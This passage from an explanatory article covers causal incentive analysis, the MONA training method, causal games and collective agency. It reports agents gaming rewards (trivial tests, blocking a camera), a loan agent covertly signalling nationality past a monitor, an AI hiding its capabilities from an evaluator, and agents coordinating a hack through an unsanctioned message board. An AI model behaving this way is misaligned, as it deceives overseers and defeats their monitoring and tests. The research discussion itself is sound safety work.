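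This example measures harm by how many people an option harms, regardless of how badly. It also changes the baseline with every comparison. If the baseline stays fixed, utility minus λ times harm gives each option a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. The choice of baseline then matters even more, because the whole ranking depends on it.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which an option is harmful if its average utility is lower than that of standard care. Trials can measure this, and the definition never gives circular rankings. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that modern medical ethics may in practice equate avoiding harm with giving a "due standard of care", which differs from avoiding counterfactual harm. However, averages cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Whether that counts against the interventionist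 definition depends on a moral question that mathematics cannot settle, which is whether a death caused by a doctor is worse than one the doctor failed to prevent.

### The same argument for language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the causal argument about incentives to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

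maximise r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

In an invented example, an agent writes tests and then code that has to pass them. An overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and simple ones 0.8. The code then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on simple ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours simple tests, 1.8 to 1.5. MONA uses only the overseer's score at the first step, so it favours thorough tests, 0.9 to 0.8.

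The researchers draw both methods as causal influence diagrams. Using the definition of an instrumental control incentive, they prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive on all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward later. They describe the recommender trained on a frozen preference model as a special case of MONA.

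They tested MONA in three environments, the first two with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each case, MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards.

- Writing tests and then code: the ordinary agent learned to write correct but very simple tests. It got high rewards and did badly on hidden tests. The MONA agent got lower rewards but did better on the hidden tests.
- Deciding on loans: the agent first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. By construction, nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality hardly ever caught it. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
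- Pushing a box into a hole in a grid world: the agent could block the camera that ends the task, and so earn the reward twice. It learned to do so when training looked far enough ahead, but not with MONA.

To test whether nationality affected decisions in the loan experiment, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed, so nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions. It is less clear that the agent learned to hide this because of the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded it in the tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

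In another variant, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the task, instead of asking an overseer. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, because approval now depended on the action's consequences. This restored the missing path from the summary through the later decision to the reward.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns the expected test answers. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to influence its overseer's approval, so it could learn to make a bad action look good. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a model might still pursue a long-term trick because of habits it learned elsewhere.

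### Missing arrows and lost performance

All of these methods can fail if the causal graph is wrong. A designer who marks political opinions as delicate but overlooks mood leaves the recommender with an incentive to influence mood. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) list this among the limits of path-specific objectives, along with the difficulty of observing states such as beliefs. MONA needs less knowledge of the environment because it removes the path in the training code. It doesn't use later rewards to train an action, so nobody has to list the ways the action could affect them. However, MONA removes helpful long-term effects along with harmful ones, unless the overseer foresees the helpful ones.

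Performance can therefore fall, as clicks do in the invented recommender. The researchers say an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to discover something like "move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a mistake, because an overseer would not have approved it. This would be a loss in Go, where the reward is exactly what the designers want.

When the reward is flawed, some of the reward an agent loses under MONA does not reflect worse performance. The MONA agent that wrote tests got less reward than the ordinary agent but produced better code. To tell whether a drop in reward is a real loss of performance, a developer needs an independent measure like the hidden tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor directly. They intended it for later systems whose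 plans people could no longer evaluate.

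## How do causal models handle agents that respond to one another?

Real agents often adapt to one another, unlike the fixed target in Sahbane and colleagues' deception experiments. When they do, the effect of an intervention depends partly on which agents know about it. Hammond and colleagues' causal games can represent this dependence. A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Fixing the agents' policies turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, as it does with a single agent.

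### A job market with three kinds of equilibrium

The main example goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, based on whether the worker has a degree, because it can't observe the worker's temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

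If the firm thinks the worker is hard-working with probability r, hiring gives it 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2 and rejecting gives it −r. It should therefore hire whenever r is above one third. University doesn't make anyone a better worker in this game, so a degree matters only as a sign of temperament. There are three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Worker | Firm | Worker's average utility |
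|---|---|---|---|
| No university | Never goes | Hires workers without a degree, and would hire one with a degree with some probability q between 0 and 1 | 5 |
| Mixed | Never goes if lazy, goes half the time if hard-working | Hires workers with a degree, and hires those without one with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| All university | Always goes | Hires workers with a degree, and would hire one without a degree with some probability q of at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

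In the mixed equilibrium, one third of the workers without a degree are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about hiring them. A hard worker is also indifferent about going to university, because going yields 5 − 1 = 4 and not going yields 4/5 × 5 = 4. In the no-university equilibrium, the firm never meets a worker with a degree, so its plan for such workers doesn't affect its payoff.

### Arrows between decision rules

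The ordinary graph of this game has an arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's, because the firm sees whether the worker has a degree. It cannot show that the firm's whole hiring rule depends on which workers go to university. Hammond and colleagues therefore add mechanism variables, like those in Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graphs, and draw an arrow into each decision rule from every mechanism the agent considers when choosing that rule.

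In the job market, the worker's rule depends on the firm's and the firm's rule depends on the worker's, so the arrows form a loop. Causal graphs normally have no loops, and causal inference normally assumes that the mechanism behind one variable doesn't depend on the mechanism behind another. Agents that respond to each other violate both assumptions. A model with a loop can have no solution or several, and the job market model has several.

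The modeller describes how agents choose by adding a rationality relation for each decision. The relation lists the decision rules that the agent might adopt under each setting of the relevant mechanisms. It can list more than one, since the agent may be indifferent between them. Usually the listed rules are the agent's best responses. In that case, if each agent makes only one decision, the policies that satisfy all the relations are exactly the Nash equilibria. A modeller could instead let agents adopt any nearly optimal rule, or choose at random.

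Some of the arrows between mechanisms turn out to be unnecessary. Koller and Milch had already defined when one decision matters to another. The rule for D′ is "strategically relevant" to the rule for D if a change in how an agent makes D′ can change the best way to make D. To test for this, we add a node D̃′ with an arrow into D′. The rule for D′ is irrelevant exactly when

D̃′ ⊥ U^D | Pa^D ∪ {D}

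As in the test for useful observations, Pa^D is what the agent observes and U^D is the set of its utilities downstream of D.

Suppose D is the firm's decision, D′ is the worker's, and D̃′ is the rule the worker follows in making it. The graph contains the path D̃′ → D′ ← T → U, where T is the worker's temperament and U is the firm's utility. Two arrows meet at D′, which the firm observes, so the path is open and the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's choice of rule. This is because what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree depends on who gets degrees. If the firm also observed T, the path would be blocked, and the firm could choose its rule without considering the worker's.

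Hammond and colleagues extend the test to all mechanism variables and to other rationality relations. If rationality requires only a best response, a mechanism can also be relevant because it affects what the agent observes. A best response may prescribe any action in situations that never occur, so the set of best responses depends on which situations occur. For example, the share of hard workers in the population is relevant to the worker's rule in this sense, although it doesn't change what a worker of either type should do.

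### Announced and secret interventions

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if the agents learn of it before they choose their policies. It changes a mechanism variable, so the agents play a slightly different game. A "post-policy" intervention changes an ordinary variable and leaves every policy unchanged. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order of moves in the game.

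The job market shows how much this can matter. Besides interventions, the table includes the simple observation that a worker went to university.

| What happens | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|
| An observer sees that the worker went to university | 3.5 or 4 |
| A lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows | 4.25 |
| The same lottery, but the firm doesn't know | 1.75 to 4.25 |
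| Someone forces all workers to go, and the firm knows | 3.5 |
| Someone forces all workers to go, but the firm doesn't know | −1.5 to 3.5 |

Observing the worker at university rules out the equilibrium in which no one goes. In the mixed equilibrium, only hard workers go, and they get 4. In the equilibrium where both types go, the average is 3.5.

The lottery does not depend on temperament, so if the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing about temperament from a degree. This makes r one half for everyone, so the firm hires everyone. The average cost to the worker is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average.

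If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its existing hiring rule. In the mixed equilibrium, the half with degrees average 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the other half average 4, so the overall average is 3.75. In the no-university equilibrium, the worker gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (5q − 1.5) = 1.75 + 2.5q, which ranges from 1.75 to 4.25. In the all-university equilibrium, the formula is the same but q is at most 3/5, so the worker gets at most 3.25. A secret lottery is therefore never better for workers than an announced one, and can be much worse.

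If someone secretly forces all workers to go to university, the workers get 3.5 in the mixed and all-university equilibria, where the firm hires everyone with a degree. In the no-university equilibrium they get 5q − 1.5, where q is the probability that the firm hires a worker with a degree. Hammond and colleagues give only −1.5 and 3.5 as the answer, which are the values when q is 0 and 1. But they define the answer as the set of values across all equilibria, and their list of equilibria allows every q between 0 and 1, so the answer should be the whole range from −1.5 to 3.5.

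Real regulations are usually pre-policy, meaning that agents can adapt their behavior to them. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. Their model has two insurers, and 28% of customers never switch. The rest can switch at a cost of £38. Before the ban, renewing customers pay £244 and new ones £206. After it, one insurer charges all its customers £288 and the other charges £250, so the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the ban would backfire unless switching also became cheaper.

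However, the prices after the ban don't seem to be an equilibrium of the model as described. Customers who can switch away from the more expensive insurer would pay £288 whether they stay or leave. If they stay, the cheaper insurer could attract them by charging £249, which would roughly double its profit. If they leave, the more expensive insurer could keep them by charging £287. The case study illustrates well how to state a regulator's question formally, but its answer is unreliable.

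### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions about games need an extra assumption about how agents randomise. Suppose a security robot has a 0.5 probability of patrolling when it is day and the same probability when it is night, and we see it patrol during the day. Whether it would also have patrolled if it had been night depends on whether the same random draw determines its choice in both cases or each case has its own draw, as with the coding agent's luck numbers. The robot's policy is the same either way, so it can't determine the answer. Hammond and colleagues therefore adopt the convention that there is a separate draw for every situation and every decision rule.

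A further difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. If a change is secret, policies stay the same, so we can apply the usual three steps within each equilibrium that fits the evidence. Suppose a worker didn't go to university, and we want to know how the worker would have fared by going. The evidence rules out the all-university equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, a worker without a degree is lazy with probability 2/3, so university would have taken 5/3 off the worker's payoff on average, leaving 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33. In the no-university equilibrium, the worker would have got 5q − 1.5. The full answer is again the whole range from −1.5 to 3.5, although Hammond and colleagues report only 3.5.

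If agents would have known about an imagined change to their game, they might have chosen other policies, so we need to decide how much we can infer about the imagined equilibrium from the actual one. The "simplicity principle" is to solve the changed game from scratch. The "closest possible world principle" is to keep every decision rule that the change could not have affected. Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in their examples, but acknowledge that it can discard evidence. They also provide an algorithm for applying the closest possible world principle.

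### When only some agents know

Some agents may know about a change that others don't. For example, a firm might not know that a worker has another job offer, while the worker doesn't know that the firm has a new hiring quota. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to such cases. It proves that any intervention can be built from four operations: replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, replacing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one.

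They also prove that an analyst can always arrange these operations in stages, undoing some where necessary, so that each agent's view of the game matches one of the stages. Their algorithm solves the game at a stage, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more, makes the next changes and repeats. If a stage has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one at random, so a single run doesn't find every solution.

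In one example from Mishra and colleagues, a reward has the opposite of its usual effect because only one agent knows about it. Alice and Bob are prisoners who get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Both normally confess, for a total of four years. Then someone tells only Alice that they will both go free if both stay silent. Mishra and colleagues suppose that Alice now picks silence or confession at random while Bob still confesses. The expected total rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years. But this result depends on Alice ignoring that confessing is still at least as good for her whatever Bob does.

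Commitment is another case where it matters who knows. Suppose a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. In the mechanised graph, this commitment fixes the leader's decision rule and leaves the follower free to respond.

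Committing to a random choice can give the leader a higher payoff still. If the leader plays top half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to play top two thirds of the time, which gives the leader 3.67 if the follower plays right. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, but playing top slightly less often makes it prefer right and reduces the leader's payoff only slightly.

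A secret commitment to bottom is a mistake. The follower still plays left, so the leader gets 1, which is less than it would get without committing. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 here, but their own payoffs give 1.)

A designer can also use the graph to stop one agent's policy from depending on another's. For example, if the firm in the job market can no longer see degrees, its rule no longer depends on the worker's. The firm then hires everyone, and no worker has a reason to go to university. Mishra and colleagues measure how robust such a dependence is by the smallest number of variables a designer would have to change to break it.

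*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) applies causal games to deterrence, where one side decides whether to send a warning and an adversary decides whether to carry out an aggressive operation. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) instead derives a game from a structural causal model. Each step in the game is an intervention on the variables that the agents control.

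### Solving a game in parts

All of these calculations require the equilibria, which can be slow to find. Finding them is faster if the game has subgames, which are parts that we can solve without considering the rest. In a causal game, a subgame must include every variable whose mechanism is relevant to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two of its members.

Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. Robot one fills orders quickly or slowly, and may break things if it is quick. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. By patrolling it can repair breakages, but it may get in robot one's way. The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

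| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one is quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one is slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Robot two sees robot one's move, so the rule robot one used to choose it doesn't matter to robot two's decision. We can solve that decision separately for each move. Robot two should patrol after a quick move and not after a slow one. We then use these answers to solve robot one's decision. If robot one had ten possible moves, robot two would have 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic rules, but we would only need to work out ten choices.

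Subgames also help rule out implausible equilibria. In one Nash equilibrium, robot two always patrols and robot one is quick. But if robot one were slow, robot two would lose 1 by patrolling, so its threat to patrol isn't credible. A "subgame perfect" equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring every agent to play a best response in every subgame that can arise.

If robot two patrols only after quick moves, robot one gets 2 either way. A stricter requirement, "trembling hand perfection", breaks the tie by allowing for occasional mistakes by the agents. Robot one gains if robot two forgets to patrol after a quick move and loses if robot two patrols after a slow one, so robot one should be quick.

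Game trees, the usual way to represent games with several moves, also show the subgames in this example, but the graph can show more subgames. Suppose the firm in the job market cares only about whether workers have studied. Its decision isn't a separate subgame in the tree, because each of the two temperaments has its own branch and the firm can't tell which branch it is on. The graph shows that temperament no longer affects the firm's utility, so we can solve the hiring decision first. A tree can also have exponentially more nodes than the graph has variables. Hammond and colleagues report that their software finds equilibria much more efficiently with the graph's subgames than with a tree.

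This doesn't help with the original job market, where each rule depends on the other and there are no smaller subgames. Mishra and colleagues say that their algorithm is intractable in general. They add, citing *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), that such algorithms are practical only with few agents, few actions and a fairly simple graph.

### Agents that forget

Solving a game in parts also requires agents to remember enough. Hammond and colleagues use a condition called "sufficient recall", which requires that the relevance arrows among an agent's own decision rules form no loops. Agents that never forget satisfy it, as do some that forget. Under this condition, the game always has a Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision, but otherwise such an equilibrium may not exist.

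*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) argues that forgetting is relevant to AI agents and is easier to model in them than in people, because it is clear what an AI agent will and won't remember. In an extreme case, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls absentmindedness, an agent can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before.

A lone agent that remembers everything never gains by randomising, but one that forgets can. For example, a robot without memory comes to two identical doors, one after the other. It scores 0 for entering the first, 4 for entering the second and 1 for passing both. If it always enters, it scores 0, and if it never does, it scores 1. If it enters each door it reaches with probability 1/3, it averages 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1, or about 1.33.

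Forgetting also makes games harder to solve. When two agents have exactly opposed interests, finding a solution becomes NP-hard if either has imperfect recall, so no known method is fast on every large game.

### Agents that disagree about the game

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs, and note that relaxing this assumption would add complications they don't address. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption for multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which causal games build on.

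In one example, a person tests an AI agent for honesty. The agent's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it reports them as either high or low. The person can see the true level. Deploying an honest agent is worth 1 to the person, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying the agent is worth 0. The agent gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. If both understood this, the agent would report truthfully and the person would deploy it.

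But the agent thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the person can't see its true level and would lose 5 by deploying a highly capable system. In the game the agent imagines, it can always report low capabilities, and the person will still deploy it because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 is more than 0. So a highly capable agent hides its capabilities, and the person sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one.

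Foxabbott and colleagues represent such cases with a set of possible games. For each game, they specify what every agent believes about which game the agents are playing. This covers beliefs about beliefs to any depth. They prove that Nash equilibria still exist, but consider them unrealistic when agents' beliefs conflict, so they propose limiting the depth of the beliefs instead. The analyst finds the best response at the deepest level, then the best response to that at the level above, and so on up to the real game. This seems a better description of the test, but it requires knowing what each agent believes about the others.

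### Do agents play equilibria?

Even when all agents understand the game, there may be many equilibria, and stricter definitions don't always reduce the number. For example, trembling hand perfection doesn't narrow the range from −1.5 to 3.5 for secretly forced attendance. Suppose that in the no-university equilibrium a few workers go to university by mistake. If lazy workers make this mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones, the firm should reject people with degrees. If they make it less than twice as often, the firm should hire them. If they make it exactly twice as often, any q is optimal, and the definition allows all three cases.

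When a game has several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether something is true in all of them, reporting bounds, or assigning probabilities to the possible policies. Mishra and colleagues use a strict test for whether an intervention helps workers find jobs: the worst equilibrium afterwards must be at least as good as the best one before. Making every worker hard-working passes because the firm then always hires the worker. Leaving the game unchanged fails because the worker's probability of getting a job in the mixed equilibrium is only 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.85.

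How to model agents that aren't in equilibrium is less clear. Causal games predict where agents could settle after an announced change, but not how long they will take or what happens in the meantime. An older framework, settable systems, can include the procedures by which agents learn and choose among equilibria, but the modeller has to know those procedures. Rationality relations can describe agents that are only roughly optimal, but the modeller has to know how they fall short. Hammond and colleagues concede that the equilibrium they assume for insurers and customers isn't truly realistic. Mishra and colleagues leave tests on larger examples to future work.

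With language-model agents, an experimenter could compare announced and secret versions of the same change. If the model's weights are frozen, describing the change in every agent's prompt gives them all a chance to adapt, much as in a pre-policy intervention. Leaving out the description makes the change post-policy, unless the agents discover it themselves. A difference between the two sets of runs would show that knowing about the change affects what the agents do, but not that they had reached an equilibrium. That requires checking whether any agent could do better by changing its own policy.

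## When do several agents amount to one?

The models of the job market and of home insurance treat each company as a single agent, although the people in it may want different things. Modellers of AI systems also have to decide whether to treat a group as one agent. This matters for safety because several simple agents could together pursue a goal that none of them has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as an agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational chooser in place of the group, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on its members.

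### When one model can stand in for another

The test relies on causal abstraction, the theory of when a coarse causal model and a detailed one describe the same system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a gas. A litre of gas contains about 10^22 particles, but we can work out how heating changes its temperature and pressure without tracking any of them.

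Total cholesterol is an example of a failed abstraction. It is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk, which is why early trials disagreed about whether cholesterol was harmful.

An abstraction needs two translations. A value mapping τ turns detailed values into coarse ones, such as the motions of particles into a temperature. An intervention mapping ω turns detailed interventions into coarse ones, such as a change in those motions into "heat the gas". If V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the coarse ones, the consistency condition is that, for every intervention i that ω translates,

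P(τ(V) | do(i)) = P(V* | do(ω(i)))

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and use only the coarse model. No coarse model of total cholesterol can satisfy this, because both diets translate into the same intervention but lead to different rates of disease.

Jørgensen and colleagues extend the condition to causal games, where interventions change mechanism variables such as decision rules and payoffs. A game can have several equilibria, so each side of the equation becomes a set of distributions, one for each equilibrium. The two sets must match with or without an intervention. An abstraction is "strong" if every setting of each coarse mechanism corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

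A decision in the coarse model belongs to an agent with utility U if its decision rule is a rational response to U, usually a best response, under every setting of the other mechanisms. Any behaviour is a rational response to a constant utility, so an agent counts as "non-trivial" only if its decision rule differs between at least two of those settings.

### The actor-critic puzzle

In the actor-critic system from *Discovering Agents*, the actor takes the action for which the critic predicts the highest reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the action taken. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which depends only on how accurate its prediction is.

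No directed path runs from either part's decision through the state to that part's own utility, so by the single-agent criterion, neither part has an instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet the system as a whole brings about states with high rewards. Kenton and colleagues credit an early version of this puzzle to Paul Christiano, who questioned incentive analysis because of it. They get the sensible answer by using a coarser diagram with one agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues note that this choice came without an argument.

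An example with invented numbers shows why it works. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise the system ends up in state 0. The probability of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. But if the experimenter also freezes the critic's original predictions, the actor keeps taking action 1.

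The coarse model leaves out the critic and has a single agent that takes the action with the higher expected reward. It also predicts action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all state and reward probabilities, and that the coarse one is a strong abstraction. Because the coarse model contains the path from action through state to reward, the ordinary criterion now allows the whole system to have an incentive to control the state.

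The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action taken. Suppose the critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and, wrongly, 0 for action 1. The actor then takes action 0, and neither the actor nor the critic gains by changing alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, but the one-agent model leaves it out. The abstraction holds only if the critic has learned about actions the actor doesn't normally take, for instance because the actor sometimes explores. The one-agent model also can't describe what happens if someone tampers with the critic, because it has no variable for the critic.

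### A shared goal is not enough

Agents with the same utility can still fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each scores 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for each. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the consistency condition fails. By contrast, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* counts agents with a shared utility as one.

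These two agents would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Both would then choose 1. They could still fail if there were a tie. If matching on 0 also scored 2, one agent might choose 0 and the other 1, each expecting the other to follow.

The researchers also prove that some groups cannot form a non-trivial agent. Suppose the coarse model is a strong abstraction and two conditions hold:

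- The mechanisms that make up the coarse decision are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The value mapping is injective on the direct causes of the coarse decision, meaning that it never merges two different detailed values into one.

The coarse decision then does not qualify as a non-trivial agent. If none of the members ever changes its rule, the group's response to a given situation can't change either. The second condition is necessary because merging values can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, the rate of heart disease at a given level of total cholesterol changes with people's diets, even if the body responds to LDL and HDL as before.

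Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help rule out collusion in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. This proposition wouldn't cover debaters that are still learning, since they adapt to each other. The researchers describe it as a first example, and they aim to later develop a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

The proposition also depends on what counts as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define this. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The collective test seems to have the same problem. For example, a group of language models with frozen weights might respond to a new goal described in their prompts. If we treat the prompts as ordinary observations, the models' decision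 rules never change, and the proposition can rule out a non-trivial agent. But the proposition doesn't apply if we treat the prompts as part of the mechanisms, because the rules then do change.

### Countries that vote on pollution

To test approximate collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, q. Citizens benefit from their country's pollution up to a point, but dislike Q, the total pollution from all countries. The interventions reduce how much individual citizens want pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

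The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model instead gives each country c a utility of the same form as a citizen's:

U_c = A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q²

If countries choose their best responses, each one pollutes

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q

where α_c = A_c/B_c expresses how much the country wants to pollute and δ_c = D_c/B_c how strongly it reacts to the total. For example, two countries with α = 12 and δ = 0.1 would pollute 5 each. If a tax lowered α to 9.6 in the first country, it would pollute 3.9 and the second would pollute 5.1, because the fall in the total makes extra pollution less costly.

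The researchers estimated each δ from how a country reacted to interventions only on citizens of other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into values of α, and tested it on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the outcome without interventions. The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

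| Voting method | How a country decides | Error of the coarse model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make honesty the best policy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

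The first result mainly checks the method. Adding up citizens' utilities gives a utility of the form that the coarse model assumes, so the researchers knew in advance that a perfect abstraction existed. Median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit. However, the simulation drew all citizens' preferences from the same fairly narrow ranges, so it doesn't show whether a polarised country would also behave like one agent.

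The random dictator method did worse than the baseline, which the researchers attribute to its intervention mapping being hard to learn. But in any single vote, each country follows one citizen's utility, so it behaves exactly like an agent of the assumed kind. The model fails because a country's goal can change from one vote to the next, and the model has to predict pollution without knowing who the dictator will be.

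A low error is also weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because once δ is fixed, some value of α fits any level of pollution. If the two countries in the example polluted 7 and 1 for reasons unrelated to any goal, α values of 15.6 and 3.6 would still reproduce those levels exactly. The network receives the interventions in every country as input, so it can learn whatever values of α fit. A harder test would estimate a country's α from interventions on its own citizens, then keep that α fixed while predicting how the country reacts to new changes abroad.

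Jørgensen and colleagues don't restrict the intervention mapping in their definition, because they think the right restrictions depend on the context. They present the simulation as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism. It shows how to fit a collective-agent model and that the fit can be close, but it doesn't show that real countries or groups of AI systems are agents.

### Acting together and sharing an intention

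Many philosophers require more than predictable behaviour before they count several agents as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from John Searle, in which people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A group of dancers might make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle says the difference lies in their intentions.

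Accounts of those intentions vary. Michael Bratman's account requires each person to intend the joint activity and to intend that their plans fit together. If you plan to paint a house green all over and I plan to paint it purple, we don't share an intention to paint it. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that individuals' ability to plan, with a few further elements, is enough for small groups to act together. Gilbert argues instead, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". On her view, if Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack gets too far ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him.

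The causal test requires none of this. It might still distinguish the dancers from the people escaping the rain, because interventions can reveal differences that watching doesn't. If someone held back one dancer, the others might rearrange themselves to save the performance, while the people in the rain would probably keep running. But a group could pass the test without any shared intention. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets and pollinating insects as possible examples of collective agents whose members have different objectives. Conversely, two people who intend to paint a house together could fail the test if they coordinate badly.

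Philip Pettit's account of group minds is closer to the causal test. Suppose three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each thinks it fails only one condition, but they each name a different one. If they vote on the conditions separately, every condition passes two to one, and the group takes a train that every member would have rejected. Pettit concludes that a group that decides this way can have a mind of its own. Critics reply that the members' own efforts to keep the group consistent may explain its behaviour just as well. This objection matters less for the causal test, which only requires that modelling the group as one agent predicts its behaviour well, even if a more detailed explanation exists. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to capture everything that philosophers mean by agency.

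The weaker requirement seems useful for safety, because a group of AI systems could be dangerous even if its members don't share intentions, and their intentions are hard to establish. But passing the test wouldn't settle whether the group is responsible for what it does, or whether its members owe each other anything.

### Groups of language-model agents

The question arises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR. The report describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. No published work appears to apply the collective-agency test to this incident, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave language-model agents to future work.

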